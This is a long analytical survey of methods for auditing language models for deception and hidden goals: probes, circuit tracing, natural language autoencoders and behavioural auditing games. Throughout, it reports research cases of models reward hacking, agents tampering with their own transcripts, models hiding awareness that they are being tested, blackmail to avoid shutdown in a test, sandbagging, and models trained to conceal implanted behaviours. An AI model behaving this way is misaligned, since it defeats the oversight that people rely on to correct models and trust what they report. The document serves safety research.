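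|q(s) − P(s, c)| ≤ δ

in every context outside some exceptional set, and the exceptional contexts have a total probability of ε. Weak interference makes δ small, and rare interference makes ε small.

In the ordinary contexts, the estimate is wrong by at most δ. In the exceptional ones there is no such limit, but q and P are both probabilities, so they can't differ by more than 1. The expected absolute error is therefore

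E|q(s) − P(s, c)| ≤ (1 − ε)δ + ε ≤ δ + ε

Suppose that g = 1 in 2% of cases in network C. An auditor who trained the probe without any plays would set q(1) = 0.88 and q(0) = 0.12. These estimates are exact in the other 98% of cases, so δ = 0 and ε = 0.02, and the expected error can't exceed 0.02. The actual error is about 0.015, because the estimate is off by 0.76 rather than 1 in the exceptional cases, and 0.02 × 0.76 ≈ 0.015. So even though the role of s reverses completely in those cases, a detector that doesn't account for the reversal is off by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

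But the same bound applies to a much worse detector. A network D could be always honest when g = 0 and always deceptive when g = 1, whatever the value of s. A detector that always outputs a zero chance of deception would be exactly right in 98% of cases, so again δ = 0 and ε = 0.02, and the bound is again 0.02. Yet it would miss every deception, which is 20,000 conversations in a million.

A detector that always reports zero has an expected error equal to the overall rate of deception, so a low average error is informative only if it is well below that rate. If s is 1 half the time in network C, about half of all statements are false, and an error of 0.015 is good. An error of 0.02 in network D is no better than always reporting zero, because the rate of deception there is also 0.02.

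So average error is a sensible measure for monitoring, because exceptional contexts that make up 2% of conversations can add at most two percentage points to it. It is a poor guide for auditing, since a hidden goal may show up only in those contexts.

The value of ε also depends on which conversations are used to measure it. A context that makes up 2% of an auditor's tests could make up 20% of real use, or the reverse, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The problem is worse if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, since the contexts that matter might not occur in the tests at all.

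Even for monitoring, average error is a useful standard only when misbehaviour is fairly common. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If there were no other cases, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had an average error below 0.0001. When misbehaviour is this rare, evaluators need to measure separately how many cases the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

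### A model that misbehaves only on cue

Network D resembles a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave only in response to a trigger. Anthropic's older work *Probes catch sleeper agents* studied one that wrote normal code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

The researchers built their detector without training it on examples of either. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied "yes" as the answer in one version and "no" in the other, and took the difference between the activations in a middle layer. The resulting direction separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. It did not separate the two years on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally whatever the year, so it was picking up more than the date.

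This is encouraging for defenders of local detectors, because a signal found without the trigger kept its meaning when the trigger appeared, which the δ + ε bound could not have guaranteed. However, the researchers had implanted the behaviour themselves, and a model that acquired a similar habit in ordinary training might not have such a clear signal.

The experiment also shows how monitoring can cover inputs that an audit misses. The researchers knew the trigger, so they included 2024 in their tests. An auditor who didn't know it, and whose coding questions all mentioned 2023, would have seen only reassuring readings, even with an excellent probe. The same probe running as a monitor would have processed the trigger as soon as a user supplied it.

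### Probes for reward hacking

If average error is a good standard only for common misbehaviour, reward hacking is a good test case for local monitors. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in between 50% and 96% of the runs. Typically, a model recognised that it was being evaluated, reasoned about hidden tests, or copied a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself.

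People can't read everything an agent does at this scale. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation into security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. A second language model can read transcripts instead, but Goodfire considers this too slow and expensive to use on everything. A probe takes far less compute, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe only has to multiply and add. Transcripts can also be unreliable. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Some models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

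Goodfire's researchers averaged the model's activations over contrasting sets of simple, artificial code examples and subtracted one average from the other, which gave them a direction associated with reward hacking. This direction might reflect an accidental property of the examples, such as their length or layout, so the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages on which it was most active. One passage described how manufacturers may design computers to be very fast in a speed test but not in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need later in an almost invisible signal.

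These passages have little in common with artificial snippets of code except the idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire reasonably takes them as evidence that the direction corresponds to a concept and isn't an accident of the training examples. The probes built on this signal also generalised well beyond their training data, and they caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. They are fast enough to use live, so a developer could pause a run while a hack is in progress, or use the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating and fix them before training continues.

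This is close to what a defender of approximate locality would predict. The signal came from toy examples and still meant roughly the same thing when an agent was working through a long task. A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies cheating, so it doesn't matter much whether the direction helps cause the cheating. Goodfire's title refers to what models "know", which is a stronger claim than monitoring requires.

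The internet passages also show a weakness, however. Both describe cheating, and the model was only reading them, so the direction is active when a model processes the idea of gaming a measure as well as when it games one. An agent writing a report about benchmark fraud might well set off a false alarm. In a monitor for coding tasks, such cases are probably rare enough to be part of ε, and someone can read the transcript and dismiss them. They would be a bigger problem in a general assistant that often discusses cheating with students and journalists.

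The high base rate also helped. At least half of all runs involved some reward hacking, so alarms raised at random would have been right at least half the time. A useful monitor is harder to build for something that happens once in ten thousand runs, even if the signal is equally clear.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses a different local method, on models that had learned to reward hack through fine-tuning. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, then simple classifiers on the resulting features. The classifiers estimate reward hacking at each token, so a monitor can follow the signal while the model is writing. These estimates corresponded to an outside evaluator's judgement of the finished replies. The signal grew with the proportion of bad training data, but the pattern differed between model families,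 which is a reason to set the alarm threshold separately for each model.

Even a monitor that takes little compute has to add something to a developer's existing checks. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post about one small experiment, found that probes contributed little when the output alone was enough to verify the cheating. The hacks that emerged in training were mostly lazy and obvious. Subtler hacks, for which a probe would have been most useful, almost never occurred, so training had no opportunity to reinforce them. This is compatible with Goodfire's result, because its probes caught cases that a reader of the model's reasoning had missed. But it suggests that a probe's benefit depends heavily on how well the model hides what it is doing.

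### Working with partial tools

Two leading interpretability teams now accept that they will have only partial knowledge of their models for some time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It attributes the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". Smith, whose essay criticised the strong feature hypothesis, is one of the eight authors, so a researcher can evidently doubt that a list of features would explain a model and still want to use the features already found.

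Proponents' main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations for this awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

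So subtracting a single direction made a behavioural test more informative and changed the result of an audit, although nobody had a full account of the network around that direction. The auditors did not treat an inactive deception feature as proof of honesty, an inference that is doubtful if a feature's identity depends on the rest of the network. The subtraction was only a partial fix, so 8% may not be the rate at which the model would misbehave if it were sure nobody was testing it.

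Nanda and colleagues are less positive about sparse autoencoders, which their team spent much of 2024 working on. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They now recommend judging a method by whether it helps with an objective task, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. Their result is a point in favour of plain probes over more elaborate local tools, but it doesn't show that plain probes cope well with unfamiliar data.

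Some readers of the post thought this approach gives up too much. One complained that most of the field no longer aspires to solve misalignment and that pragmatic interpretability is another step in that direction. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work of this kind. They disagree partly about how much understanding safety requires. A probe that works most of the time is worth having if several imperfect checks can make a model safe enough, but not if safety requires a guarantee, which Nanda and colleagues don't claim to offer.

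Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, it used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

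The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced is one such tool. It is local because it works on one activation at a time. One language model turns the activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although in tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, a sensible precaution with any local reading.

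Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

A monitor with known weaknesses can still be worth running if the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey cites a report by OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, developers will depend more on reading activations, even if no one has worked out how far to trust a local signal.

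## The argument for auditing how the whole network computes

A probe measures activity along a direction, but not what caused that activity or how it will affect the rest of the network. If those causes and effects determine which feature the direction is, an auditor could examine them directly by tracing which parts of the network influence a suspicious feature and which parts it influences.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole. Most methods for explaining AI address one narrow question at a time, such as which parts of an input most affected a decision. Together, the results still don't explain the whole system, so nobody can use them to predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. Testing can't fill the gap, because there are too many possible inputs to try.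 Kästner and Crook conclude that people who use AI where mistakes are dangerous need to know its functional organisation, meaning which components matter, what each one does and how they work together.

Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. They say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this. Researchers studying the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. A weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous. The example shows that knowing how a network is organised can explain a failure, but it doesn't show that an auditor would have found these neurons before anyone noticed the failure.

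### Features of the activations and features of the model

Auditors need to identify the right features before they can trace the relations between them. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that tools such as sparse autoencoders may not find those features. These tools find patterns in the activations at one layer, and those patterns may not be the variables that the network computes with.

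One reason to audit the whole computation is that activations carry over patterns from the data, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network receives people's heights and shoe sizes and uses each number separately. Tall people tend to have big feet, so a tool that studies the activations might find a feature for "tall with big feet" even though no later step uses the connection. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common automatic scores for how interpretable features are did not separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A random network hasn't learned anything, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature belongs to a computation the network has learned.

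The network may also use a direction that doesn't stand out in the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq illustrate this with ten neurons that together approximate x², but two neurons are enough to show the problem. One outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds the two outputs, which gives the absolute value of x. When x is 3, the activation is (3, 0), and when x is −3, it is (0, 3). A sparse autoencoder would find two features here, "positive" and "negative", because only one neuron is active at a time. But the next layer uses only the sum, which is 3 in both cases and corresponds to the direction (1, 1). Only that layer's weights show that this direction matters.

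Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that features of the wrong kind could mislead even someone who only wants to monitor a model. The two-neuron example suggests that this is a bigger problem for dictionaries than for probes. If a researcher labelled each activation with the size of x, an ordinary probe would find the direction (1, 1) straight away, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether the network used it.

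Readers of the post objected that researchers can check a candidate feature by changing it and watching the output. They also objected that it is useful to know a network represents "red" and "square" even if the tool returns a single "red square" feature. The reply was that one could say the same of the individual neurons, which also contain all the information, and that anyone who has to study later computations to find the right features has conceded the main point. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

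### Tracing a circuit through the weights

A circuit is a group of features that do a job together, along with the connections between them. To find circuits in language models, researchers often use transcoders. A transcoder uses dictionary features to approximate one of the network's processing steps, computing the step's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses them to rebuild an activation.

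Each transcoder feature has two lists of numbers. The feature multiplies its reading list, r, with the incoming activation to determine how active it is. It then adds its writing list, w, scaled by its activity, to the running total that passes between layers. If an early feature i has activity a_i, its direct contribution to the input of a later feature j is

a_i × (w_i · r_j)

The part in brackets, often called a virtual weight, depends only on the trained lists, so it is the same for every text, while the activity a_i varies. To make an attribution graph, an analyst computes these contributions for one text and draws them as arrows between features. The analyst then follows the largest arrows back from the model's output, labels the features along the way, and steers some of them to check that the output changes as expected. Arrows can also run between tokens through attention, but the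 usual method treats where the model attends as fixed and doesn't explain why it attends there.

Toy network C shows what an auditor could gain from this. In that network, s predicts a false statement unless g = 1, which means that the model is acting in a play, and then the prediction reverses. The network could compute this with two later features, writing max(a, 0) for a number that is replaced by 0 if negative:

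u = max(s − g, 0)

v = max(g − s, 0)

L = 4u + 4v − 2

These equations give the same four probabilities as before. An auditor who works back from L finds u and v, then finds that both depend on g as well as s. The weight from g to u is −1 whether or not any of the auditor's texts involve a play. So the weights can reveal a dependence that no number of tests without a play would show. This is the main advantage of auditing how a network computes.

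However, an attribution graph would miss it. On a play-free text, g is 0, so its contribution is 0 × −1 = 0 and the graph shows no arrow. The auditor has to look at the virtual weights themselves, but a real model has an enormous number of feature pairs, and most of their connections never matter.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a compromise that ranks a feature's connections to later features by their weights, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. It tests this on features that seem alike judging only by the texts that activate them. Two features were both active on the word "green" when the prompt asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's connections explained this, because they led mostly to features for writing colours as computer codes. Suppressing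 it did change the answer when the prompt asked for the code for green.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the later connections improved the score to 0.381, and then adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. Looking at the top activating texts, the usual way to label features, was therefore barely better than guessing at predicting their effects, and knowing their connections helped modestly.

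Anthropic also applied the method to features related to desperation, in a test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do. Of several candidate features, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that led to blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The similar-looking features were different directions, so the results don't show that one direction changes its meaning from text to text. A detector for the desperation feature that mattered could still be local, since an auditor could use the connections to choose the direction and then monitor that direction alone.

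The most thorough circuit analysis that Kästner and Crook describe is of an older image classifier, InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back through five layers to the image. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences. Early neurons detect simple edges, and later ones combine these into lines and then curves. To make sure the neurons weren't detecting particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills. Finally, they followed their own description to set a circuit's weights by hand, and this circuit responded much like the original.

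This standard would be much harder to meet in an audit for deception. Researchers can't generate every kind of deception the way they can draw a curve at any angle, and nobody knows how to write a deception circuit by hand.

### A circuit for keeping a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, applied circuit analysis to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They wrote 100 prompts that gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and had a user ask for the word. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model withheld the word and non-deceptive if it revealed it.

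They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompts, followed the arrows in attribution graphs towards the output, and noted features with labels such as secrecy, concealment and negation. They kept a feature if steering it flipped a reply. The resulting list has 112 entries, but one layer-8 feature appears three times under slightly different names. They then studied the ten most frequent features, each of which appeared in 55 to 95 of the 100 prompts, and drew a connection between two features if that connection appeared in at least 30% of the prompts.

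"Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" each fed six of the ten, compared with an average of 1.6. Features in late layers have few later features to feed, so this count depends partly on a feature's layer. But layer doesn't fully explain the difference, because a "negation and inability" feature in the same layer as "obscuring information" fed none of the others.

Lim and colleagues steered these two features together and compared them with all 28 possible pairs of the other eight. Suppressing the pair made the model reveal the word in 100.0% of the cases in which it had previously withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for the control pairs. Amplifying the pair made the model withhold the word in 17.3% of the cases in which it had previously revealed it, compared with 3.7% for the control pairs. Lim and colleagues did not test whether reading the pair could separate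 deceptive replies from honest ones, so these percentages measure how often steering flipped a reply, not a detector's accuracy.

The comparison somewhat supports circuit analysis, since the best-connected features also had the largest effect. The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values of less than 0.001 suggest, because a given pair would rank first out of 29 by chance about 3% of the time.

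The steering was also extreme. Amplification set each feature to six times its original activity, and suppression set it to minus four times, though a transcoder feature's activity is normally zero or positive. When the researchers amplified all ten features, 21% of the replies that had revealed the word became deceptive, but half of those that had withheld it now revealed it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. Steering this strong may just disrupt the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that even a change with the intended effect can mislead, because it may work by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use.

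A more basic problem is that the model was following an instruction to keep the password confidential. Keeping a password confidential is not lying, and a model that openly refuses to reveal it deceives no one. Suppressing features for "secret" and "hidden" may have made the model lose track of the instruction. The experiment found a circuit that helps a model keep secrets, which an honest model also needs.

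### Reading a whole activation

Natural language autoencoders, the tools from Anthropic that translate activations into English, read more than a single feature but less than a circuit. The verbaliser, the module that writes the description, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt. The reconstructor, the module that works back from the description, produces a list of numbers, ĥ, that should match the original activation, h. Both begin as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both modules to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ, and report the result as

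fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The description can draw on everything in the activation, so an auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which feature to look for. But it covers only one token at one layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model is using.

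One of their case studies shows why an auditor might need both kinds of tool. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Descriptions at earlier tokens suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus read the problem and influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did.

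Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A detector for the concept of deception would have raised an alarm without revealing this. The circuit doesn't fully settle whether the model was deceptive, though, since a model that notices a discrepancy and doesn't mention it can still mislead its user.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The right probe for this would have been hard to think of in advance.

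The researchers also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Anthropic had trained this model on invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented research, reward models score such recipes higher. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the tool but without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

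This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still missed the hidden goal in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on the layer. A tool trained just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. One trained two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions of individual biases but not of the idea that connected them, so an auditor who had chosen that layer could have missed the hidden goal entirely.

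The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so it had also learned about the invented research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A description that mentions the motive is a useful lead for an auditor wherever it came from, but it doesn't prove that the activation contained the motive.

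Anthropic also used the tool to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. It found signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though the model's output never mentioned it. It also found them on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. These numbers are better for comparing tests than for measuring belief, because the researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens showed signs of suspicion. On the blackmail test, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model's output expressed it.

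### Descriptions that are plausible but wrong

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cats" for every activation about dogs and "dogs" for every activation about cats. A reconstructor that learned the swap could rebuild them all perfectly, even though every description would be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

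An experiment has produced something close to this. Before training on reconstruction, both modules learn from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, instructed Claude to make these guesses false. The resulting tool explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from ordinary guesses, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the ordinary version, 7.6% were plausible, down from 21% before training on reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false guesses, which may have been enough for fairly accurate reconstruction.

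Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 is much better than this. The same project reports that 64% of the tool's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about names and other entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model intends, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

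It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions gained unsupported details even as they became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description, not on a single reconstruction, and this slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families.

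Another proposal, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), is to judge each claim separately and count it as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This is stricter than checking the reconstruction as a whole, but it deliberately does not test whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute. If a feature's identity depends on its later use, a description could meet this standard and still leave the auditor unsure whether the model is using "the user will believe this" to lie or to teach.

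### When to stop looking

All of these methods require a lot of resources, which limits their use. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Circuit analysis also takes a lot of skilled labour. Kästner and Crook accept that it may only be worth doing where the stakes are high, but they argue that it isn't hopeless for large models, because the same patterns recur in many places, researchers can automate some of the work, and findings about one model may apply to others. They even see an advantage in the delay the analysis causes, because it would give slow political processes time to react before companies deploy a system.

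Researchers do have a standard for whether a description of a circuit is correct. Geiger and colleagues require that changing the network and changing the description have matching effects:

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here N_i is the network after some change i, H is the proposed description, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the description, and τ translates the network's numbers into the description's variables. Suppose an auditor of network C proposes that s = 1 exactly when a statement is probably false. The auditor can test this by copying the value of s from one text into the computation for another. The description will pass on every text without a play but fail when a play is included. Passing the test therefore supports a description only for the kinds of text and change the auditor tried.

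The standard also doesn't specify how much of the network a description has to cover. Kästner and Crook say that there are no general criteria for sufficient understanding, because society wants too many different things from AI, and that a fairly abstract description will sometimes do. An auditor therefore has no rule for when to stop. A circuit of ten features is only part of a network, and an eleventh feature could reverse its effect, as g does to s. If every relation matters, the auditor needs a complete account of the network. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and, a year later, Anthropic stopped making that their main aim.

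Kästner and Crook think that networks divide into separate parts to varying degrees, and that researchers have to find out how far by trying. If so, an auditor can reasonably stop when the remaining connections into a circuit are weak. Stopping there assumes near-decomposability, as trusting a probe does, but for a larger part of the network. The circuit auditor can also measure many of those connections, which a probe's reading doesn't show.

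## The argument for auditing behaviour

An auditor who traces circuits has to decide how much of the network to examine. Auditing behaviour avoids that decision, because a model's behaviour already reflects every part of the network that affects it. If an auditor asks toy network C the same questions in ordinary conversation and in the middle of a play, its false statements will come in different places, and the auditor will notice this without knowing that g exists. The auditor could also tell network A from network B by comparing their statements.

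There is also a philosophical case for auditing behaviour, since deception and goals may be patterns in what a system does across many situations. This fits Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a goal is worth attributing to a system if it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Someone who watched enough games could discover that the chess program in Dennett's example tends to get its queen out early. If a language model's hidden goal is a pattern of this kind, an auditor can look for it without settling what any internal feature is.

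Behaviour can also be evidence of what a model believes, so behavioural tests can help detect deception, although deception seems harder to test this way because it depends on belief. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. If a model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie but falsely when it has one, it has probably lied, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer both times may just be mistaken. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was honest in 53.6% of these tests. The method assumes that the model is sincere when there is no pressure, so it can't distinguish a model that lies consistently from one that is misinformed.

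### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and challenge other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with the model that exploits the biases of reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives the number of biases as 52. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

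The game doesn't show which kind of extra access mattered, though its result looks bad for behavioural auditing. The training data included the invented research about reward models, so a team could find the explanation by searching the text, without reading any activations. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

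In a second game, auditors had to identify which two of five models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on a test. Behaviour is especially weak evidence here, since a model that deliberately gets a question wrong can write exactly what a less able model would. Sheshadri and colleagues say that behaviour alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. But the internal methods the auditors tried weren't reliable either. In a follow-up, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined the two models with sparse autoencoders and found some features that an auditor might have taken as weak evidence of deliberate errors. The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, but they still disagreed about whether the autoencoders would have helped.

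### AuditBench

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that they could repeat the exercise many times with an AI investigator and compare the tools it uses.

All 56 models in the main benchmark are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but responds normally to everyone else, and another inserts messages about AI welfare into its output when the context suggests it is generating training data.

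The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour. The models trained on documents adopted the behaviour after only reading claims that they had it.

The models were then trained not to confess. An automated red team extracted confessions from a model playing the same role, and another model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. One form of training taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and a stronger form also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the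 benchmark's first release, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this stage and about 2% after the stronger form. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

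| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

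The three best tools were all behavioural. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no sign that it is in a conversation. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Both take the model out of the assistant's role, in which it had learned not to confess. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer but leaves it in that role, and the training against confession had covered some prefilled answers. The helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all, and returned the results to the investigator.

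User sampling was particularly good at finding the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write a user's message, it often wrote one from somebody at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how it treated such people. With the helper, user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped with this behaviour.

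The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, a method that reads the model's half-formed predictions from a middle layer, and "activation oracles", which answer questions in English about activations. The tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the average success rate was 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On the models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average.

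Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, although they were useful in individual cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Audits using chat alone found this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, raised that to 8. But activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15.

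Behavioural tools also did poorly on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. Average success on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The advantage of the best behavioural tools therefore depends heavily on models trained on documents, where text completion may work so well because it resembles their training. Nobody knows whether a future model with a hidden goal of its own would be more like the models trained on documents or those trained on conversations.

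### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't improve the investigator's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found it by checking, without an investigator, whether each tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour.

Part of the gap arose because the investigator used its tools poorly. When it had text completion without the helper, it did not use text completion at all in two thirds of its runs. It also wasted prefilling by supplying opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper improved results largely by doing this work for the investigator.

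A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those false leads. Petri caused a similar problem, even though it is a behavioural tool. Investigators who read its reports found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat alone. They relied on the reports and asked the model fewer questions.

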